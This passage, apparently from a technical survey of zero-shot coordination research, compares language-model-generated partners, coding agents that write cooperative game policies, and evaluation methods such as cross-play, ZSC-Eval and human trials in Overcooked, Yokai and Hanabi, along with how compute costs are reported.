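| Waits for the soup, then serves | 53 | 112 |

Without the second partner, CoMeDi would lead 88 to 47. PopGen's cooperator changed jobs to suit its partner. With the partner that loaded and started the pot, it put 0.2 onions per episode in the pot and served 8 soups. With the two serving partners, it loaded about 5 onions and served none. CoMeDi's cooperator loaded onions about twice as often as PopGen's for the two serving partners, so it had learned that job better.

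The test probably favours PopGen somewhat, because its training partners and the test partners are all short programs that stick to a role. The baselines trained instead with neural networks that had learned to play with copies of themselves. Teiletche and colleagues did not test with people, which they acknowledge is needed to show that the method helps human–AI coordination.

### Four partners were enough in one kitchen

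The team varied the number of distinct behaviours in Overcooked from one to eight, filling the rest of the eight-partner pool with copies to keep the training budget constant. Diversity rose from 0 with one behaviour to 0.51 with four, then levelled off. With one or two behaviours, every cooperator scored close to zero with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst-partner score reached as much as 39 on average. Adding the fourth behaviour raised the average score by 34%, and further ones added little.

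Four partners may be enough because this kitchen offers few jobs to divide. The test is also narrow, since two of its partners load the pot and the other two serve. Judging by the scores, the two serving partners are nearly identical, since PopGen's cooperators earned 53 with each and those from different seeds earned 0 with each. In a game with ten incompatible conventions, four partners would leave out at least six, however well the language model described them.

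### Writing the cooperator directly

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools for editing files and running programs. Chirra and colleagues give the agent a description of the game's rules, observations and rewards, a template to fill in, and a graphics processor for test games. The agent can't see the simulator's source code or search the internet. Chirra and colleagues tell it to write a policy that will score well with partners written independently by others, but it can measure only how well its policy plays with a copy of itself.

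Each run lasts up to two hours. The agent writes a policy, plays test games, records what it changed and why, and then chooses the version it expects to do best with unfamiliar partners. The language model plays no part in the game after that. Every run starts from an empty workspace with a differently worded prompt, so that two agents can't agree merely because they read the same sentence. Two subscriptions of about $200 a month each were enough to reproduce the experiments, though the same usage would cost much more at the usual rates.

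Chirra and colleagues' main comparison uses four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, with six runs each. Several weaker models mostly scored lower. The table shows the four main models' scores when policies from independent runs play together in OvercookedV2, where some chefs can't see the recipe and a wrong dish loses 20 points. The methods considered for the "best earlier" column include self-play, Other-Play, Gessler and colleagues' stored states, and three population methods.

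| Kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play | Best earlier method | Coding agents, lowest of the four | Coding agents, highest of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 1 | 112 | 174 | 197 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 13 | 62 | 162 | 211 |
| Grounded Simple | 46 | 46 | 129 | 137 |
| Grounded Ring | 6 | 83 | 130 | 150 |
| Test-time Simple | 6 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time Wide | 23 | 23 | 120 | 218 |

These are large margins, but the Fictitious Co-Play column is weak evidence about whether varied partners help. In Demo Cook Simple its cooperators scored only 22 with their own copies, so they had barely learned to cook. Maximum Entropy training scored 1 both with copies and between runs. The cooperators' training seems to have failed because of the hidden recipe, before conventions became an issue.

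In four of these kitchens, a chef can pass on the recipe without any agreed code. In the Demo Cook kitchens, the chef who sees the recipe can put the first ingredient in a shared pot, and the other can look in the pot and fetch more of the same. One of Claude Opus 5's programs does this. In the Grounded kitchens, pressing a button displays the recipe but deducts 5 points. A reader of the rules can work out both solutions, whereas reinforcement learning must find them by trial and error while agreed codes also earn reward.

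The Test-time kitchens have no such signal, so partners must work out what their signals mean during the game. In one program that GPT-6 Astra wrote for the smaller kitchen, the chef who sees the recipe leaves markers on a counter and records which ingredient the cook adds after each pattern. The chef reuses patterns that worked and tries others when the pot stays empty. If the signal changes after cooking has begun, the cook's half of the program treats the change as a correction. The repeated meeting-point game requires the same kind of adaptation, but here a language model wrote the rules for it before the game began.

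Chirra and colleagues describe the agents as learning from self-play alone, but some agents introduced variety themselves. In the smaller Test-time kitchen, a Claude Fable 5.1 agent wrote a small population of alternative partners to test its policy, using almost no computation. Some of these partners could not read the policy's two-marker signal, so the agent added a rule to switch signals when the cook seemed confused. The policy earned exactly 180 with its own copy both before and after this change, so self-play could not have revealed the weakness.

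The results were similar in Yokai, a game in which two players look at hidden cards, move them to group the colours, give hints, and decide when to stop.

| Version of Yokai | Best earlier method, between runs | Same four coding agents, between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 cards, perfect memory | 4.8 | 4.7 to 7.3 |
| 9 cards, imperfect memory | 0.3 | 4.3 to 6.9 |
| 16 cards, perfect memory | 0.0 | 4.2 to 8.0 |

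Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in 25 games of the second version, and both GPT-6 Astra (6.5) and Claude Fable 5.1 (6.9) did better.

### Why older models failed

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They found that agents using models such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 struggled in games much simpler than Overcooked, whether the agents chose each move directly or wrote a whole program in one attempt.

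One was the cat-and-dog game, in which Bob gains 10 points for guessing Alice's animal correctly and loses 10 for guessing wrong. The penalty for showing him the animal is 5 points in this version instead of 8, so showing it guarantees 5 points. If Bob reads the light as Alice intended with probability p, signalling earns 20p − 10 on average, which is better than showing the animal only when p is above 0.75. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for the cat. In one game it wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason for the choice, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, wrote that "light on" naturally meant the dog. Alice lost points, although both models had been told to aim for a high score with strangers.

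Programs had the same problem for a different reason. Many put cat before dog and "on" before "off", which paired "cat" with "on". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which paired "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order is no safer because it depends on the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). In another game, the agents could choose a lever worth slightly more than the rest or one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Both choices are sensible, but the two models treat different ones as obvious.

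As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose a short text, called a coordination-friendly definition, that independent developers could agree to give their agents. Their hand-written version, which is close to the idea behind Other-Play, tells agents to avoid any signalling code that an equivalent code could replace and any division of roles that the players could swap. These instructions brought both GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast to a steady 5 points in the cat-and-dog game. But in a ten-round version of the game, where players can establish a code as they go, they cut Grok's score from 96 to 50 and GPT-5.2's from 83 to 50, because the agents took the safe 5 points in every round and never formed a code.

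Better models explain part of the later success. Chirra and colleagues repeated the one-attempt method with GPT-6 Astra, and its programs beat the strongest earlier reinforcement-learning method in nine of ten environments. Feedback also helped. Across three models and ten environments, refined programs outscored the agent's first submission in all 30 comparisons and outscored the one-attempt programs in 25. Some of the weaker recent models still did badly where partners need a shared code. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, scored 8 and 4 in the Test-time kitchens.

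Capability is only part of the explanation, though. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option in the cat-and-dog game far less often than the older GPT-5.2, yet Sol's refined programs scored 155 and 202 in the Test-time kitchens. Those kitchens last hundreds of steps, so a wrong guess about the code wastes one dish and can be corrected, while the one-shot game gives no chance to correct it.

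### Hanabi with conventions that people wrote

Human Hanabi players often agree on conventions before they play. Chirra and colleagues gave some agents the written beginner level of one popular set, the H-group conventions, which covers matters such as when a hint means "play this card" and when it means "don't discard it". They then paired the resulting programs with a pair of bots trained on over 147,000 human games, and with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program by Hanabi enthusiasts that follows the H-group conventions.

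| Agent | Between runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a large entropy bonus | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no conventions given | 18.74 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

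A high score between runs does not guarantee a high score with other partners. High-entropy self-play, in the first row, has the best score between runs but loses more than half of it with the bots trained on human games. Claude Fable 5.1's programs lose almost nothing, even when Fable was not given the conventions. When Fable was given them, its score with the Will-Hanabi bot came within a point of the 21.05 that the bot earns with a copy of itself.

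The hybrid in the last row uses a program to choose the convention and reinforcement learning to acquire the skill. It is a neural network trained on

self-play loss + λ × average of −ln π(the program's action),

with λ at 0.2. The second term pushes the network towards the move that the program would make in the same situation. Neural networks track long histories of hints better than the programs do, which probably explains why the hybrid gains about 3 points over Astra's programs between runs. It also scored more with the Will-Hanabi bot than that bot scores with its own copy.

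### Agreement between models and coverage of strangers

Two agents can do well together because each copes with many kinds of partner, or because both tend to make the same choice. Suppose two coding agents play the single-try game with ten numbered meeting points, and each goes to point 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. They meet 81% of the time, but either agent would meet a stranger who always goes to point 7 only about 1% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the score between runs whether agents share a habit or can cope with many kinds of partner, and language models that learned from much the same text are likely to share such habits.

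The generated programs contain signs of this. In the larger Test-time kitchen, one Claude Fable 5.1 program signals recipe 0 by standing on the left and recipe 1 by standing on the right. In the smaller kitchen, another Fable program marks the top counter for recipe 0, and a GPT-6 Astra program starts from the "spatially aligned code", as described in its comment. The rewards don't favour matching the first recipe with the first position, though people might well make the same arbitrary choice. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that shared knowledge from training on text may help independent programs coordinate, and note that people also rely on a common understanding of what actions mean.

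Programs written by different models worked together. In every tested OvercookedV2 and Yokai setting, pairs drawn from the four main models beat the best score that earlier methods reached when pairing agents from different runs. The highest scores usually came from pairing GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1, which come from different companies. Similar training text could explain this cooperation as easily as general skill.

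The models might simply have memorised the benchmark. Chirra and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to name the six OvercookedV2 kitchens, describe their coordination problems and draw them, and another model marked the answers. GPT-6 Astra named none and earned 10% of the marks. Claude Fable 5.1 named all six and earned 66%, though no model drew a kitchen exactly. Knowing the benchmark seems to have helped little, since Astra's programs averaged 170 between runs over the six kitchens and Fable's averaged 176. In two kitchens that the researchers designed themselves, Astra's programs scored 66 and 77 between runs, compared with 31 and 36 for plain self-play. In one of the two, the self-play agents scored higher with their own copies, 90 against Astra's 74.

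These tests are good evidence against memorised solutions, but they don't rule out shared habits, which would carry over to a new kitchen just as well. Changing the instructions is a better test for them. When Chirra and colleagues asked the same models only to maximise their self-play score, the stronger models wrote more specialised programs, with a wider gap between self-play and cross-play scores. The models can therefore write policies that clash, as well as compatible ones when asked to prepare for unfamiliar partners. The programs that revise their signals during a game also do more than follow a default.

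Only the Hanabi results include partners from outside the language models, and those results are mixed. Fable's programs did as well with the bots trained on human games as with each other, but without the written conventions they lost 4.6 points with the Will-Hanabi bot, and GPT-5.6 Sol's lost 11.3. Chirra and colleagues deliberately left out the usual varied test populations, arguing that a population can be diverse without resembling anyone the agent will meet. That is a fair objection to many tests in this field, but leaving them out means that OvercookedV2 and Yokai have no tests with a partner that a language model didn't write. Having people play those two games with the programs would be the most direct way to find out how much of the agreement extends to other partners.

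## How coverage and cost are measured

A cooperator's true score is its average return over the partner distribution, which nobody knows. Researchers instead test it with agents from other runs of the same method, agents from other methods, models that imitate people, scripted agents, or a few dozen volunteers. The choice of test partners can reverse a ranking of methods, as can the choice of which resource to count as the computational cost.

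### Other runs of the same method

Cross-play between seeds is the usual test because it needs only the finished agents. Researchers also use it as a stand-in for a harder test, in which separate teams each program the method from its description and then pair their agents. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this substitution for Other-Play in the card game Yokai. They made 22 versions of the program, varying details such as the type of network, its initial weights and the learning-rate schedule, and trained eight seeds of each. They dropped the 11 versions that played poorly with their own copies. The remaining agents averaged 4.89 points when paired within a version and 4.85 when paired across versions.

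The result supports the shortcut for one method in one game. But one team wrote every version, and a real unfamiliar partner could come from a version like the 11 that the team dropped. Implementations of the same method can also differ greatly in strength. In two-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents trained from different seeds scored 14.94 together in tests by Hui and colleagues, 21.77 in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) and 23.65 in tests by Lupu and colleagues.

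Cross-play tables also make results look more certain than they are. Eight seeds form 28 pairs, but one weak agent lowers the score of seven of them, so the pairs aren't independent. Wolski and colleagues therefore use each seed in only one pair per version when they calculate error margins.

### Partners from outside the method

Kang and colleagues also pair each cooperator with agents from other methods. *ZSC-Eval* points out that the pool in such tests often includes agents that some of the cooperators trained with, which gives those cooperators an advantage. Removing these agents leaves each method facing a different pool, and some pools are easier than others.

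Test partners that were not used in training can also behave much like the training partners. Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with the self-play agents in ROTATE's test set, probably because, as Wang and colleagues note, its own training partners were self-play agents too. *ZSC-Eval* found that populations trained with different seeds, settings and network architectures still behaved much alike.

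Human proxies avoid this overlap, but they learn from little data. The recordings that Carroll and colleagues released with Overcooked contain about 16 human-human games per kitchen, according to *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026). A proxy has no example to imitate in situations that never came up in those games.

Scripted partners let researchers choose exactly which conventions to test, but someone has to write each script, and the scripts may still miss the conventions that matter. *ConventionPlay* uses scripts that match the conventions seen in its trained population, so the test can't reveal a convention that training never found. It also uses adaptive test partners, each trained as a best response to some of the scripts. A cooperator has to work out which conventions an adaptive partner can follow, but doesn't need to do this with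 a fixed script.

Some papers report the score with the worst partner in the set. This exposes failures that an average hides, but one useless partner can make every method score zero. The worst-partner score can also reward the wrong behaviour. In the single-try game with ten meeting points, a cooperator that always goes to the most popular point scores 0 with its worst partner, while one that chooses at random scores 0.1. The random cooperator therefore ranks higher, even if most strangers go to the popular point.

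### How ZSC-Eval chooses partners and scores

*ZSC-Eval* builds a test set that doesn't depend on the methods under test.

1. Draw a random reward function, which adds bonuses or penalties for up to three events to the game's own reward. A chef with a penalty of 20 for fetching plates, for instance, will tend to leave the plates to its teammate.
2. Train a partner on this reward alongside a teammate that maximises the ordinary reward. The teammate becomes an approximate best response to the partner.
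3. Discard any partner that can't deliver a single soup with its best response.
4. From as many as 194 candidates, choose a subset whose best responses differ as much as possible, and add half-skilled checkpoints of the chosen partners. The final set has 20 or 30 partners per kitchen.

The fourth step uses best-response diversity. The toolkit counts how often the best response to each partner i triggers each event and stores the counts in a vector θᵢ. The diversity of the set is the determinant of the matrix K, where Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ. Suppose the two events are loading an onion and serving a soup. Best responses with counts (10, 0) and (0, 10) give a determinant of 100 × 100 − 0 = 10,000, while counts of (10, 0) and (9, 1) give 100 × 82 − 90² = 100. Two partners with identical best responses give 0, even if the partners themselves behave differently.

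The measure depends on which events are listed. For example, two best responses that circle a kitchen in opposite directions may load and serve equally often, so they would count as duplicates under the determinant, even though direction is a real convention in Coordination Ring.

To score a cooperator c with partner π, the toolkit computes best-response proximity:

J(c, π) / J(BR(π), π).

Proximity divides each score by the best achievable score with that partner, which stops skilled partners from dominating the average. Suppose the best achievable score is 200 points with an expert and 40 with a beginner. Cooperator A scores 160 with the expert and 10 with the beginner, while cooperator B scores 120 and 36. A has the higher average return, 85 against 78. But A's proximities are 0.80 and 0.25 and B's are 0.60 and 0.90, so B has the higher average proximity, 0.75 against 0.53.

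The toolkit then averages only the middle half of the proximity scores. This reduces the effect of outliers but can hide a gap in coverage. A cooperator that scores 0 with four of 20 partners and 0.9 with the other 16 has a plain average of 0.72, but its middle-half average is 0.9. Errors in the trained best responses also affect the scores. Wang and colleagues use a similar ratio and raise a partner's upper bound whenever an agent scores above it.

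### Does it agree with people?

*ZSC-Eval* compares its rankings with those from games with 145 people in two kitchens. The methods ranked are Hidden-Utility Self-Play, Maximum Entropy training, Fictitious Co-Play, plain self-play and COLE, which trains each new agent mainly with the partners that its population finds hardest to work with. The table gives the rank correlation with the human results, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Self-play came last in every test, which raises all the correlations, so the right-hand columns leave it out.

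| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring, without self-play | Counter Circuit, without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ZSC-Eval* | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.80 |

In Counter Circuit, tests with self-play partners ranked the four better methods in nearly the opposite order to tests with people. The *ZSC-Eval* rankings matched the human rankings best, but two rankings of four methods match by chance one time in 24, and the comparison covers only two kitchens.

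The toolkit has its own bias towards methods that build partners much as it does. Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which like the toolkit builds many of its partners from random event rewards, came first in 13 of the 27 benchmark rankings. People also ranked it first in Counter Circuit, but third in Coordination Ring.

The results also depend on the choice of kitchens. The methods differed little in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, where even self-play did well. They differed more in kitchens with several recipes or a narrow corridor. With the more skilled half of the partners, the methods reached a smaller share of the best possible score and gained less from a larger training population.

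### The Off-Belief Learning reversal

In Hanabi, a method can rank among the best with one test partner and among the worst with another. Off-Belief Learning stops agents from inventing private codes for hints. An agent in training interprets its partner's past moves as if a fixed policy had made them, while assuming good play from then on. The first fixed policy acts at random, so its hints reveal only their literal content. Repeating the training with each result as the new fixed policy produces levels 2, 3 and 4. The method's paper proves that for a given starting policy and a positive amount of randomness in action choice, the result is unique in games where players take turns. Perfectly trained agents from separate runs would therefore be identical.

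| Test partner in two-player Hanabi | Other-Play | Off-Belief Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Own method, other seeds | 21.77 | 23.76 |
| Bot that uses rank hints to mean "play this" | 22.81 | 14.46 |
| Bot that favours colour hints | 4.05 | 21.78 |
| Bot that imitates human games | 8.55 | 16.76 |
| Own method, other seeds (Hui and colleagues) | 14.94 | 23.80 |
| 40 ordinary self-play agents (Hui and colleagues) | 13.48 | 3.80 |

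The first four rows come from the Off-Belief Learning paper and use its level-4 agents. The rank bot is an Other-Play agent, which explains Other-Play's lead in that row. In the last row, Off-Belief Learning did worse than plain self-play, which scored 7.68 with the same 40 partners.

The 40 partners learned private codes that people probably don't use, so Hui and colleagues' conclusion that Off-Belief Learning lacks genuine ability to coordinate with strangers is too strong. In tests by Chirra and colleagues, Off-Belief Learning agents did well with bots trained on human games but badly with the Will-Hanabi bot. The uniqueness proof explains why agents trained from different seeds score highly together, but it doesn't cover partners trained any other way.

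Hanabi's scoring exaggerates such reversals because losing a third life reduces the score to zero, which can happen after a few misread hints. Chirra and colleagues note that two earlier studies of language models in Hanabi kept the points earned before the third lost life, so their scores aren't directly comparable with scores under the usual rule.

### Trials with people

Games with people are the most direct test for agents that will work with people, but researchers can't repeat them after every change to a method. The *ZSC-Eval* study paid each participant about 59 yuan for 14 one-minute games, or roughly 8,500 yuan across all participants. The participants came from a university platform and were aged 18 to 35, and 70 of them had played the original video game. Each participant played with every agent only once per kitchen, so the study provides little evidence of how a pair improves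 over time.

Simmons and colleagues observe that researchers rarely check directly whether cross-play rankings predict results with people. They plan to test this with 100 participants, who will each play ten games alone and ten with each of four agents. They will compare each participant's scores across the agents, so that a skilled player's high scores don't favour whichever agent that player did best with.

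### What a cost figure includes

Papers tend to report the resource their own method saves. The table shows what several comparisons held equal and what their resource figures left out.

| Method or study | Unit of cost | Held equal | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3T (Yan and colleagues) | Hours to train one model | Kitchen | The search for the best share of random actions |
| State blocking (Kang and colleagues) | Hours per kitchen | Game steps, compared with E3T | Tuning state blocking for each kitchen |
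| *ZSC-Eval* benchmark | Partners and game steps | 12, 24 or 36 partners for most population methods | Candidates that Hidden-Utility Self-Play discards, and training the test partners |
| ScaPT (Hui and colleagues) | Main and graphics memory | The memory limit | Training time |
| XPM-WM (Loo and colleagues) | Real game steps | Eight partners | Computation for the world model |
| ROTATE (Wang and colleagues) | Game steps in both stages | 240 to 440 million, except for Fictitious Co-Play | Tuning runs |
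| PopGen (Teiletche and colleagues) | Seconds to write a partner | The behaviour descriptions | Test games, the judge's and advisor's work, and training the language model |
| Coding agents (Chirra and colleagues) | Two hours per run, and subscription price | The time limit for each language model | Training the language models |

The omitted computation can exceed the reported computation. Wang and colleagues tuned every method on every task with 15 random configurations and two seeds each. Across seven methods and six tasks, that came to 1,260 tuning runs, compared with 252 longer runs for the main comparison. This tuning makes their comparison fairer, but a step budget for one finished agent doesn't include it.

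The same applies to earlier training. Liang and colleagues' generative model usually needs a finished partner population, and coding agents need a pretrained language model. A team that would buy access to the language model anyway can reasonably leave out its training cost, since that cost is spread over all the model's users. Chirra and colleagues used some models by subscription and also tested two cheaper ones, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at pay-as-you-go prices, which came to about $80 for the OvercookedV2 experiments.

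### When simulation becomes cheap

The number of game steps is a poor measure of computing time when the simulator is fast. Wang and colleagues ran the games and the learning on graphics processors, and each method took 4 to 6 hours on a server with four Nvidia A100 cards. Simulating 440 million steps at 1,000 steps a second would take about five days, not including learning.

When games run quickly, updating the networks and storing their data take up a larger share of the total training time. Faster software can also narrow the gap between methods, which may partly explain why E3T's lead over Maximum Entropy training was much smaller in Kang and colleagues' timings than in Yan and colleagues'. Even so, a single Yokai seed took Wolski and colleagues up to 9 hours on an Nvidia A40 card, so their 176 policies could have taken almost 1,600 card-hours. Careful evaluation can therefore take more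 compute than training the agent being evaluated. Wolski and colleagues say they tested only one method in one game because of the compute required.

Faster simulation doesn't speed up trials with people or the language model's computation. It also doesn't help with robots or commercial games that can't run on a graphics processor, so the number of real game steps is still the most useful measure of cost for them.
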